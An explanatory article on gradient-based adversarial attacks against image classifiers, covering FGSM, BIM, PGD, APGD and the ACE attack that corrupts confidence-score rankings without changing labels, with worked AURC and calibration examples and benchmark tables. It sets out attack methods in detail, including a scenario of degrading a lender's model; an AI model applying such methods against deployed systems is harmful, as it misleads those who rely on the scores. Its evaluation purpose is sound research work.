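# One-step and multi-step gradient attacks on confidence scores, and why a larger perturbation budget can do less damage

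## Confidence scores and how damage to them is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. Classifiers built on neural networks usually attach a confidence score to each answer, a number meant to be high when the answer is probably right and low when it is probably wrong. When mistakes have serious consequences, users act on the answers with high scores and hand the rest to a person.

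An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the model's output worse. Most such attacks try to change the predicted class. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes one that damages only the confidence score and leaves the class unchanged. The attack, called ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation), takes one step along the gradient of the score. In some of the paper's tests, allowing a larger change did less damage than allowing a smaller one. This is surprising because an attacker who is allowed to make large changes can still make small ones. Galil and El-Yaniv thought that attacks that take many small steps, such as the basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), might fix this problem.

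### Where the score comes from

The last layer of a typical classifier produces one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0.1, the softmax outputs are about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The model predicts the first class, and its confidence score, written κ, is usually that class's softmax output, 0.66. Galil and El-Yaniv accept any real number as κ, so long as it ranks predictions.

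Softmax is the most popular source of confidence scores. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) uses it as the main score in a comparison of 523 image classifiers. Its known weakness is that the score can be close to 1 for an input far from anything in the training data, as Gal and Ghahramani (2015) pointed out in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*.

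Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units of the network at prediction time, which is normally done only during training, and averages the outputs of several passes. The confidence score is then usually the entropy of the averaged probabilities (how evenly they are spread over the classes) or the variance between passes, with the sign reversed so that a higher score means more confidence.

A deep ensemble, the method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), averages the softmax outputs of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still rate ensembles as the gold standard in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, though the computing resources required grow in proportion to the number of networks.

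In a single pass, a Dirichlet model outputs the parameters of a distribution over probability vectors, whereas an ordinary classifier outputs one vector. The sum of these parameters acts as a count of evidence, so a small sum means the prediction is poorly supported, whichever class has the highest probability.

### Ranking, abstaining and the loan example

The standard example of using such scores comes from medicine. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, argued that a diagnostic network should pass control to a doctor when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) evaluates roughly that arrangement for cervical smears, in which the classifier keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities and defers the rest. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the same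 idea to identifying molecules from mass spectra. The user picks a threshold, keeps the predictions that score above it and abstains on the others. This method depends on the order of the scores, meaning whether right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.

Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a company that uses a model to predict which loan applicants will repay, and lends to those with the highest confidence scores. Someone trying to bankrupt the company could use a *label attack* to push applicants who will default across the model's decision boundary, so that it predicts they will repay. But this lowers the model's accuracy, and a company that monitors accuracy will notice the drop. An input pushed just over the boundary may also get a low confidence score, so the company may well reject the applicant anyway.

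A *confidence attack* changes a model's confidence scores without changing any of its predictions. Among the applicants the model expects to repay, it raises the scores of those who will default and lowers the scores of those who will repay. Accuracy stays the same, but defaulters move to the top of the list when applicants are ranked by score.

*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) adds that a careful lender would also monitor calibration, the match between scores and actual success rates, and that this monitoring can reveal a confidence attack. Some attackers might not mind being detected, since an alarm that forces the lender to take the model offline also does damage.

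### What the attacker may do

To move a score, an attacker needs to know which way to change the input. The input gradient holds that information. It is a list with one entry per input value (for a colour image, three per pixel), and each entry is the rate at which κ changes as that value goes up. For a small change δ to the input x,

κ(x + δ) ≈ κ(x) + Σᵢ (∂κ/∂xᵢ) · δᵢ

The approximation is good only near x. Farther away, the slope may be quite different, which can be a problem for any attack that takes one long step, such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

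The budget ε usually caps the change to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the attacker may choose any perturbation δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i. A budget of 0.05 is about 13 levels on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files. The inputs within reach form a cube around the original, called an ℓ∞ ball because the ℓ∞ norm measures a vector's length by its largest absolute entry. An ℓ2 ball limits the Euclidean length of δ instead, so a few pixels may change a lot if the others barely change.

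For a confidence attack, Emde and colleagues require both that δ lie in the ball and that x + δ keep the predicted class of x. The attacker is therefore limited to the part of the cube on the original side of the decision boundary, and that part can have an irregular shape.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker as one with little or no knowledge, who may still be able to query it (2025). For gradient attacks, white-box access means the attacker can compute the gradient of the target model itself. In Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box tests, the attacker can only query the target model for its predicted label, so it computes the gradient on an ensemble of other models and relies on the perturbation also working on the target model.

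### Selective risk, coverage and AURC

Coverage is the share of predictions the user keeps, and selective risk is the error rate among those. Plotting selective risk against coverage as the threshold is lowered gives a risk-coverage curve. Galil and El-Yaniv plot one for ResNet18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. The risk is about 5% at full coverage and about 0.5% at a coverage of 0.8, so dropping the least confident fifth of the predictions removes more than nine-tenths of the errors.

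The area under this curve, AURC, condenses it into one number. For n predictions it is the mean of n selective risks:

AURC = (1/n) Σₖ rₖ, where rₖ = (errors among the k most confident predictions) / k

A lower AURC is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as an estimate of the expected risk when coverage is drawn uniformly at random. Conventions differ a little (the Pap smear study integrates with the trapezoid rule and rescales the result), so values from different papers may not match exactly.

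A model predicts that six loan applicants will repay, with confidence scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.55. The first four repay and the last two default. The ranking is perfect, because all four correct predictions have higher scores than the two wrong ones. An attacker then raises the first defaulter's score from 0.70 to 0.85, above the scores of two applicants who repaid (0.80 and 0.75).

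| Applicants funded | Coverage | Selective risk before | Selective risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Before the attack, AURC is (1/5 + 1/3) / 6 ≈ 0.089. Afterwards it is (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/3) / 6 ≈ 0.186. Galil and El-Yaniv multiply AURC by 1,000, which makes these values 89 and 186. The attack more than doubles AURC without changing any prediction. A random order would give 0.333 on average, which is the overall error rate. The worst possible order, with both defaulters on top, gives 0.65.

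But the damage depends on how many applicants the lender funds. A lender who funds three goes from no defaults to one in three, while one who funds five or six is no worse off than before.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, rewrite AURC as a weighted count of errors, which makes the arithmetic easy to check. An error in r-th place from the bottom gets the weight

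1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − r + 1)

and AURC is the sum of the errors' weights, divided by n. In the example the defaulters start in places 1 and 2, with weights of 0.167 and 0.367. The attack moves one of them up to place 4, where the weight is 0.95, and (0.167 + 0.95) / 6 is again 0.186.

These weights depend only on rank and rise steeply towards the most confident predictions. Among 50,000 predictions, the size of the ImageNet validation set, an error in the most confident prediction weighs about 11.4, against an average of 1. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) regard this steep weighting as a defect. They prefer to divide the number of errors among the kept predictions by the number of all predictions. Averaged over the same six coverages, their version rises from 0.083 to 0.139, an increase of two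 thirds, while AURC more than doubles. AURC can also rise while selective risk at high coverage falls, so a comparison of two budgets should include the curves as well as the areas under them.

### Measures that depend on the values

Halve every score and AURC stays the same. Some users need more than an order, however. They want the number to mean what it appears to mean, so that of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 are right. Guo and colleagues call such scores calibrated. The expected calibration error, ECE, sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

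ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(Bₘ) the share of them that are right, and conf(Bₘ) their mean confidence.

The Brier score needs no bins. In its original form it compares the whole probability vector with the true label. Emde and colleagues use the simpler top-label version, where cᵢ is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one:

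Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − κᵢ)²

Negative log-likelihood, NLL, uses the probability of the true class yᵢ, whether or not the model predicted that class:

NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Lower values are better for all three. The next table shows the same six applicants with only the first defaulter's score changed. There are two classes, repay and default, so the probability of a defaulter's true class is 1 minus the confidence.

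| First defaulter's score | AURC | ECE, five bins | ECE, two bins | Top-label Brier | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (no attack) | 0.089 | 0.158 | 0.108 | 0.151 | 0.445 |
| 0.74 | 0.089 | 0.165 | 0.115 | 0.161 | 0.469 |
| 0.85 | 0.186 | 0.283 | 0.133 | 0.190 | 0.561 |

When the defaulter's score rises from 0.70 to 0.74, it does not yet pass anyone else's. AURC and selective risk at any given coverage stay the same, because they depend only on the ranking when the set of correct predictions is fixed. ECE, the Brier score and NLL depend on the score values and have already increased. Selective risk at a *fixed threshold* also depends on the values. If the lender decided in advance to fund everyone above 0.72, the defaulter now gets funded, and the risk rises from 0 to 1 in 5 even though the ranking is unchanged.

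The two ECE columns give very different measures of the damage from the attack at 0.85, although they differ only in bin width. Gillis and Trappenberg warn of this sensitivity. ECE also fails to reflect some changes that affect AURC, such as swapping the scores of a correct and an incorrect prediction in the same bin.

Galil and colleagues illustrate the difference between the order of confidence scores and their values with two imaginary stock-market models. Model A is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95. Its ECE is zero, but its scores are useless for telling right predictions from wrong ones. Model B is right only 40% of the time but gives 0.6 to every right answer and 0.4 to every wrong one, so an investor can discard all its mistakes. Its ECE is worse, at 0.4. AURC also favours model A, because it depends on the number of errors as well as their ranking. This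 makes it harder to compare models of different accuracy, but it is not a problem when measuring a confidence attack on a single model. The attack keeps every predicted label, so the number of errors stays fixed and any change in AURC must come from the order.

ECE and the Brier score also require a κ between 0 and 1. AURC uses κ only to rank predictions, so it applies directly to a variance across dropout passes or a Dirichlet evidence total. But an evidence total of 37 has to be converted into a probability before its calibration can be measured.

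## One-step and multi-step gradient attacks

Most gradient attacks are label attacks. They increase a loss J, usually the cross-entropy −ln p(y | x), which is the NLL of a single image. A confidence attack can use the same procedure with J set to the confidence score κ, or to −κ to lower the score. In both label and confidence attacks, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation δ that maximizes J(x + δ).

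### One step: FGSM

The cube of allowed perturbations has as many dimensions as the image has pixel values, so nobody can search all of it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced J(x + δ) with the same straight-line approximation as for κ, J(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the slope ∂J/∂xᵢ. This simpler problem has an exact solution. Each pixel value contributes its own term to the sum, so the attacker can choose every δᵢ separately. The term gᵢδᵢ can never exceed ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches that limit when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The best perturbation, and the gain in the approximated loss, are therefore

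δ = ε · sign(g), with a gain of ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute slopes. This is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. It costs one gradient evaluation, and it moves every pixel value with a non-zero slope by the full ε, however small the slope is.

The formula also explains why changes too small to see can matter. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average absolute slope is 0.001 and ε is 0.01, the predicted gain is about 1.5, enough to cut the true class's probability to less than a quarter of its original value.

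For logistic regression, which passes a single weighted sum of the inputs through a rising curve, FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM only approximates the worst case for neural networks, but a network trained on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, still misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence that neural networks behave almost linearly.

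FGSM assumes that the slopes at x still hold after every pixel value has moved by ε. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks made of many linear pieces, by computing where the straight line from an image to its FGSM version crosses from one piece to another. The two images lay on different pieces, and the networks were less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This counts against the linear explanation of why such attacks work. It is less of a problem for FGSM as a method, which needs only the signs of the slopes to be right, because a slope can change a lot before its sign flips. How often signs flip depends largely on ε.

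### Many steps: BIM and PGD

An attacker who measures the gradient again along the way can correct the direction. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this with the basic iterative method, BIM:

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ)))

Here α is the step size. Clip moves any pixel value outside the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε to the nearest end of that range, and also keeps it within the values an image can have. Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of one level on the 0-to-255 scale.

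One experiment compared BIM with FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the Inception v3 network. FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest budget, 2 levels, but did little more until the budget passed 32. BIM did more damage than FGSM at budgets below 48 levels and stopped improving beyond that. FGSM brought accuracy close to zero at 128 levels, but at that budget people could not recognise the images either.

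Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the same idea in the general form of projected gradient descent, PGD:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ)))

The projection Π sends a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For a cube, clipping each coordinate does exactly that, so a BIM step and an ℓ∞ PGD step are identical. For an ℓ2 ball, Π multiplies a perturbation that is too long by ε divided by its length, and the attack usually steps along the gradient scaled to length 1 instead of along its signs. (A confidence attack that has to keep the label has no such easy projection, because its allowed set ends at the decision boundary.)

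The usual difference between PGD and BIM in practice is that BIM starts at x, while PGD starts at a random point in the cube. The loss can have many local maxima, points from which every small move lowers it, and the starting point determines which one a gradient method climbs toward. An attacker can therefore restart PGD from several random points and keep the best result.

Mądry and colleagues examined these maxima by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions from the original image, but their losses were almost the same, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima. This was a reasonable conjecture, but every run used the same update rule, so the experiment could not reveal a weakness in the rule itself.

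Neither rule guarantees that the loss rises at every step. A careful implementation records the loss at each point it visits and returns the point with the highest loss, known as the best iterate. If x itself is among the candidates, the returned point never has a lower loss than x. Plain FGSM doesn't make this comparison, so it can return a point with a lower loss than x.

### How far the steps can reach

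Each step changes a pixel value by at most α. After T steps from x, the total change is therefore at most αT, and clipping can only make it smaller. The attacker can use the whole budget only if

αT ≥ ε

If αT is smaller than ε, the real budget is αT. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes a case of this in cybersecurity classifiers. In an earlier version of the work, PGD was weaker than FGSM on both datasets. PGD had taken ten steps of 0.01, so it could move at most 0.1, a third of the largest budget, 0.30. PGD grew steadily stronger as α increased, and it overtook FGSM at an α of about 0.05. The paper treats the problem as specific to normalised tabular data, but the arithmetic is the same for images.

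The paper recommends setting α to ε/T for each budget. This is the smallest step size that lets a pixel value reach the edge, and the value gets there only if its slope never changes sign. After a random start, a pixel value may have to cross the whole cube, a distance of 2ε. Most experimenters use larger steps. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), for example, uses 20 steps of ε/4 and describes that step size as common practice.

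| Attack | ε | α | T | αT / ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, Kurakin and colleagues | 8/255 | 1/255 | 10 | 1.25 |
| PGD on MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33 |
| PGD on MNIST, longer run | 0.3 | 0.01 | 100 | 3.33 |
| PGD on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 1.75 |
| PGD on CIFAR-10, longer run | 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | 5 |
| PGD, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* | 0.1 or 0.2 | ε/4 | 20 | 5 |

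If an experimenter compares budgets by raising ε while keeping α and T fixed, an attack that starts at x produces the same perturbations at every ε above αT. A graph of damage against ε then goes flat, regardless of the model.

### A two-pixel example

Take an image with two pixels, and let a and b be the changes to them. The budget is 0.10, and the loss rises by

3a + 8b − 100b²

The loss increases steadily with a, but it curves with b and peaks at b = 0.04. The highest point in the allowed square is at a = 0.10 and b = 0.04, where the gain is 0.46.

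At the original image the slopes are 3 and 8. FGSM therefore moves both pixels up by 0.10, and the straight-line approximation predicts a gain of 0.10 × (3 + 8) = 1.1. The real gain is 0.3 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 0.10, because b has gone well past its peak. Five BIM steps of 0.02, which just satisfy αT ≥ ε, do much better:

| | a | b | Slope in b at that point | Gain in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
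| Step 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.18 |
| Step 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Step 3 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Step 4 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Step 5 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.46 |
| FGSM, one step of 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −12 | 0.10 |

After the second step the slope in b is zero, so b stays where it is while a continues to the edge.

A single step of 0.05 would also have done better, gaining 0.30, three times as much as the full step. Overshoot of this kind is one possible explanation for what Galil and El-Yaniv saw with confidence scores. But FGSM changes both pixels by the same amount, so it can gain at most about 0.30 at any step length. Reaching 0.46 requires moving a by 0.10 and b by 0.04, which can't be determined from the gradient at the starting point.

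### How much iteration gained on label attacks

Mądry and colleagues measured the difference on networks they had made resistant to attack through adversarial training, which replaces each training image with a version perturbed by PGD. The MNIST network was small, with two convolutional layers, and was attacked with a budget of 0.3. The CIFAR-10 network was a wide version of ResNet and was attacked with a budget of 8/255. Each restart repeats the whole run, so the number of gradients is the number of steps times the number of restarts.

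| Network | Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 0 | 98.8% |
| MNIST | FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0 | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
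| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |

On MNIST, the most computationally intensive attack caused more than twice as many errors as FGSM (10.7% against 4.4%) but used 2,000 times as much computation. On CIFAR-10, a 20-step attack lowered accuracy by ten percentage points more than FGSM did. Part of the MNIST gain from 40 to 100 steps may come simply from letting pixels move further. Forty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, but one that starts at the wrong end of its allowed range may need to move by up to 0.6.

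PGD's advantage over FGSM depends heavily on the network. FGSM cut the accuracy of an MNIST network with ordinary training from 99.2% to 6.4%, so PGD could lower it only slightly further. The gap between the attacks was widest for networks trained on FGSM images with a large budget. FGSM produces such a narrow range of perturbations that these networks learned to recognise them but had no resistance to PGD. Mądry and colleagues found that at small budgets the loss was close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to produce similar images.

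### Why fixed steps stall

The example above worked out neatly because the peak in b was a whole number of steps away. Change the 8 to a 9 and the peak moves to 0.045. BIM now takes b to 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, back to 0.04, up to 0.06 again, and so on for ever. From the fifth step onwards the gain alternates between 0.48 and 0.50 and never reaches the maximum of 0.5025. (An attack that returns its last point loses a little more or a little less depending on whether T is odd or even, which is a good reason to keep the best iterate.)

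An ordinary gradient step would shrink near the peak, where the slope is gentle, but the sign function discards the size of the slope, so the step stays at α. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes taking the sign as dividing each slope by its own size, and states that a projected gradient method with this step-size rule can fail to converge even on convex problems, the easiest kind.

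A smaller α reduces the bouncing, but the attack then needs more steps to make progress and explores less of the cube. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies the fixed step size as one of three weaknesses of PGD. The second is that PGD does not adjust to the number of steps available, so the loss levels off after a few steps and the rest are wasted. The third is that it does not react when progress stops.

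Their replacement, Auto-PGD or APGD, begins with a step size of 2ε. That is the full width of the cube, so a step of that size can carry a pixel value from any position to either side. APGD then shortens the step as the run goes on:

1. At each step it takes the usual projected sign step, then blends the result with the previous move, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, to damp sudden reversals. It always remembers the point with the highest loss so far.
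2. At fixed checkpoints it reviews its progress. In a run of 100 steps these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the reviews become more frequent towards the end.
3. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also does so if the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.
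4. After halving, it goes back to the best point found so far and continues from there.

The attack explores the cube with long steps at first, then converges on a peak with shorter ones. In the altered example, halving the step from 0.02 to 0.01 and then to 0.005 is enough to reach 0.045. The user chooses only the number of steps.

### The 1,000-step comparison

Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD on adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 1,000 test images for each. To make the comparison fair, they gave PGD the same blending of moves as APGD. They ran PGD for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. Even the smallest step size covers ten times the budget in 1,000 steps, so none was too small to reach the edge of the budget. They ran APGD with step totals ranging from 25 to 1,000.

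PGD's loss levelled off below the best known value at every step size. APGD reached a higher loss in every case and almost always left the model with lower accuracy. When APGD had more steps, its loss rose more slowly at first but finished higher, because it explored for longer.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* reports that the loss stopped rising before the twentieth step and, as is common, takes this as a sign that 20 steps were enough. Given the plateaus that Croce and Hein found, this may show only that 20 steps were enough for PGD with that step size. A different method might still have found a higher loss.

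Adapting the step made only a modest difference to accuracy, though. Croce and Hein ran both attacks on 43 networks from published defences, with 100 steps and five restarts. The best PGD setting lowered average accuracy to 54.84%, and APGD lowered it to 54.00%. Even with PGD tuned separately for each network, APGD beat the best of six PGD versions on 32 of the 43. Most of its losses were on networks with misleading gradients, where PGD with a step of 2ε did best because it behaved like a semi-random search.

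Changing the loss mattered more. When the model gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is almost zero, and a computer may round it to exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack then leaves the input unchanged. Croce and Hein avoided this with a loss that takes the gap between the true class's logit and the highest other logit and divides it by another gap between logits, so the overall scale of the logits doesn't matter. With this loss, APGD brought the average down to 48.53%, more than five points lower than with cross-entropy. Attacks on softmax confidence scores can stall in the same way, because the slope of a softmax output p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which also approaches zero as p approaches 1.

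### Which attacks lead now, and what they cost

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of gradient attacks on nine image classifiers. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes (to compute the output) and backward passes (to compute the gradient). The benchmark scores an attack by how close its perturbations come in size to the smallest successful ones found by any of the attacks, so an attack that matched the smallest on every image would score 100%. Attacks such as PGD and FGSM need a fixed perturbation budget, so the benchmark ran them at a series of budgets to find the smallest that worked.

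Among ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, APGD and its targeted version, which aims at several wrong classes in turn, scored highest, at 97.5% and 97.6% respectively. PDPGD, which directly minimises the size of the perturbation, also ranked in the top five.

| Attack, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Score | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD | 97.5% | 755 |
| BIM | 94.6% | 989 |
| PDPGD | 90.8% | 992 |
| FGSM | 62.9% | 20 |

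FGSM was among the worst, more than 30 points behind BIM, even though its 20 gradients let it try about 20 different step lengths. This agrees with the two-pixel example, where no single step of any length could match five steps that could change direction. APGD was about three points ahead of BIM. Cinà and colleagues note that none of the attacks that ranked first keeps a fixed step size.

An attack's running time depends on more than the number of gradients it computes. APGD used about a quarter fewer gradients than PDPGD but took two and a half times as long to run. The choice of software can matter even more. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary of the benchmark, reports that APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another on CIFAR-10, under a limit on the total change to the image. The weaker version restarted five times by default, which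 used up its allowed passes before it could try smaller budgets. A poor result from a multi-step attack may therefore come from its settings.

AutoAttack, the ensemble that Croce and Hein built around APGD, is the usual reference for testing defences. It combines APGD on cross-entropy, targeted APGD on their new loss, an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, and a random search that needs no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. With 100 steps per run and nine target classes, AutoAttack can take 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 forward passes per image, so many researchers trim it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops the boundary attack and cuts the runs from 100 steps to 40. The accuracies it measures are about half a percentage point higher than those on the public leaderboard, so the last 60 steps add little.

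Recent attacks are designed to match AutoAttack with a fraction of its computation, mostly by changing the loss. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) keeps the PGD update and maximises the probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the true class. The step size falls from 2ε towards zero along a cosine curve, and this schedule restarts partway through. The attack returns its best iterate. With 100 steps, it beat other single attacks on 29 of the most robust public models.

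Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, show why the loss makes such a difference. In one of their examples, an attack lowers the probability of the true class to 30%, but no other class gets more than 20%, so the predicted label doesn't change. Another perturbation of the same image leaves the true class at 35% but raises a rival to 57%, which changes the label even though the cross-entropy is lower. This kind of failure affected between 1.5% and 3% of images in their tests. A confidence attack that follows the gradient of κ avoids this mismatch between loss and goal on any single image, because κ is the quantity it is meant to change. However, AURC depends on how the scores of different images compare, and the gradient for one image contains no information about the others.

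Liu and colleagues' attack, SDM, first lowers the probability of the true class and then, in stages, the probabilities of the weaker wrong classes, which leaves more probability for the strongest wrong class. They compared it with older methods on four adversarially trained versions of one CIFAR-10 network, at a budget of 8/255 and 500 steps per image. Average success rates were 49.3% for PGD, 50.1% for APGD, 52.5% for the 2017 attack C&W and 54.3% for SDM. With this many steps, adapting the step size raised the average success rate by less than one percentage point over PGD, while using a better objective raised it by three to five.

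SDM came within 0.25 points of AutoAttack on average, with 15% to 20% of the computation. The gap in computing time was far larger on one large ImageNet model, where SDM took 3.12 hours and AutoAttack took 111.92, with almost equal success rates (70.3% and 70.5%). Liu and colleagues also found APGD weak with 20 steps or fewer in total, but they divided those steps among five restarts. Each run therefore had at most four steps, hardly enough for a method that relies on reducing its step size over time.

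## The attack in which a larger budget did less damage

Unlike multi-step attacks such as BIM, ACE computes the gradient only once, at the original image, and always moves in that direction or its opposite. The loop in its code changes only the length of the step.

### The algorithm

For an image x with true label y and a budget ε, Galil and El-Yaniv proceed like this:

1. Ask the target model for its predicted class. Compute the gradient of κ for that class (in a black-box attack, on a substitute or proxy model) and keep only the signs: η = sign(∇κ(x)).
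2. If the prediction is right, try to lower the confidence, with x̃ = x − εη. If it is wrong, try to raise it, with x̃ = x + εη.
3. Ask the target model for the class of x̃. If the class is the same as before, return x̃ and stop.
4. If the class has changed, halve ε and go back to step 2 with the same η. After 15 failed tries, return the original image.

When κ is the softmax score, the attack moves correctly classified inputs towards the decision boundary and misclassified ones away from it. In one demonstration, an EfficientNetB0 network correctly classified a picture of a tank with high confidence and mistook a picture of binoculars for a tank with low confidence. After the attack, it still labelled both as tanks but was more confident about the binoculars.

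The attack does some damage as soon as one wrong prediction gets a higher confidence score than one right prediction. A label attack has to move an image across the decision boundary, so it usually needs a much larger perturbation.

Step 2 requires the true label, which Galil and El-Yaniv call a weakness for large-scale attacks. They suggest using another accurate model's predictions instead. Some attackers don't need the true label. Someone who wants to bankrupt a lender could raise the confidence of every "will repay" prediction and lower the confidence of every "will default" prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct.

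Step 3 checks the class but not the score. ACE therefore returns the longest step on its list that keeps the label, even if a shorter step would have moved κ further or the chosen step moved κ the wrong way. Plain FGSM doesn't check the score either.

### Effective ε

Suppose a correctly classified image changes class once the step reaches 0.003. With a budget of 0.005, ACE first tries a step of 0.005, which changes the class, so it halves the step to 0.0025 and stops. Galil and El-Yaniv call the step actually taken the effective ε and report one value per experiment, evidently an average over the images.

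The attack uses almost all of a small budget but a much smaller share of a large one. In the white-box test on ResNet50, a common image network, the effective ε was 0.000049 for a budget of 0.00005, but only 0.002245 for a budget of 0.005. These figures are averages, and individual images may vary widely, with some changing by the full budget and others barely changing.

Galil and El-Yaniv chose the halving and the limit of 15 tries arbitrarily and did not tune them. They expected ACE to do more damage if it shrank the step more gently and had more tries, because it would find longer steps that keep the label. In the example above, it might have found a step of 0.0029.

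### White-box damage on ImageNet

The main experiments used the ImageNet validation set and five pretrained networks, with softmax as the confidence score. This table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for the white-box attack. The last column gives the AURC of a completely reversed ranking, in which every wrong prediction comes before every right one, and is not from the paper.

| Network | No attack | ε = 0.00005 | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | Reversed ranking |
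|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.9 | 86.1 | 269 | 555.4 | 582 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 69.1 | 81 | 291.5 | 553.3 | 558 |
| MobileNetV2 | 89.7 | 112 | 377.3 | 624.8 | 638 |
| DenseNet161 | 66.8 | 82.6 | 261 | 521.6 | 566 |
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 103.4 | 361.7 | 572.3 | 617 |

The last column follows from the error rate e. In a reversed ranking, the selective risk is 1 until coverage reaches e, and e/c at any larger coverage c. The area under that curve is

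e + e · ln(1/e) = e(1 − ln e)

ResNet50's accuracy was 76.01% at every budget, as the label check guarantees, so e is 0.2399 and the worst AURC is about 0.582. A random ranking would score about 240 on the table's scale, so ResNet50's ranking was already worse than random at ε = 0.0005, as were the rankings of the other four networks. At ε = 0.005, ACE reached between 92% and 99% of the worst possible AURC. Almost all of the most confident fifth of EfficientNetB0's predictions would have been wrong.

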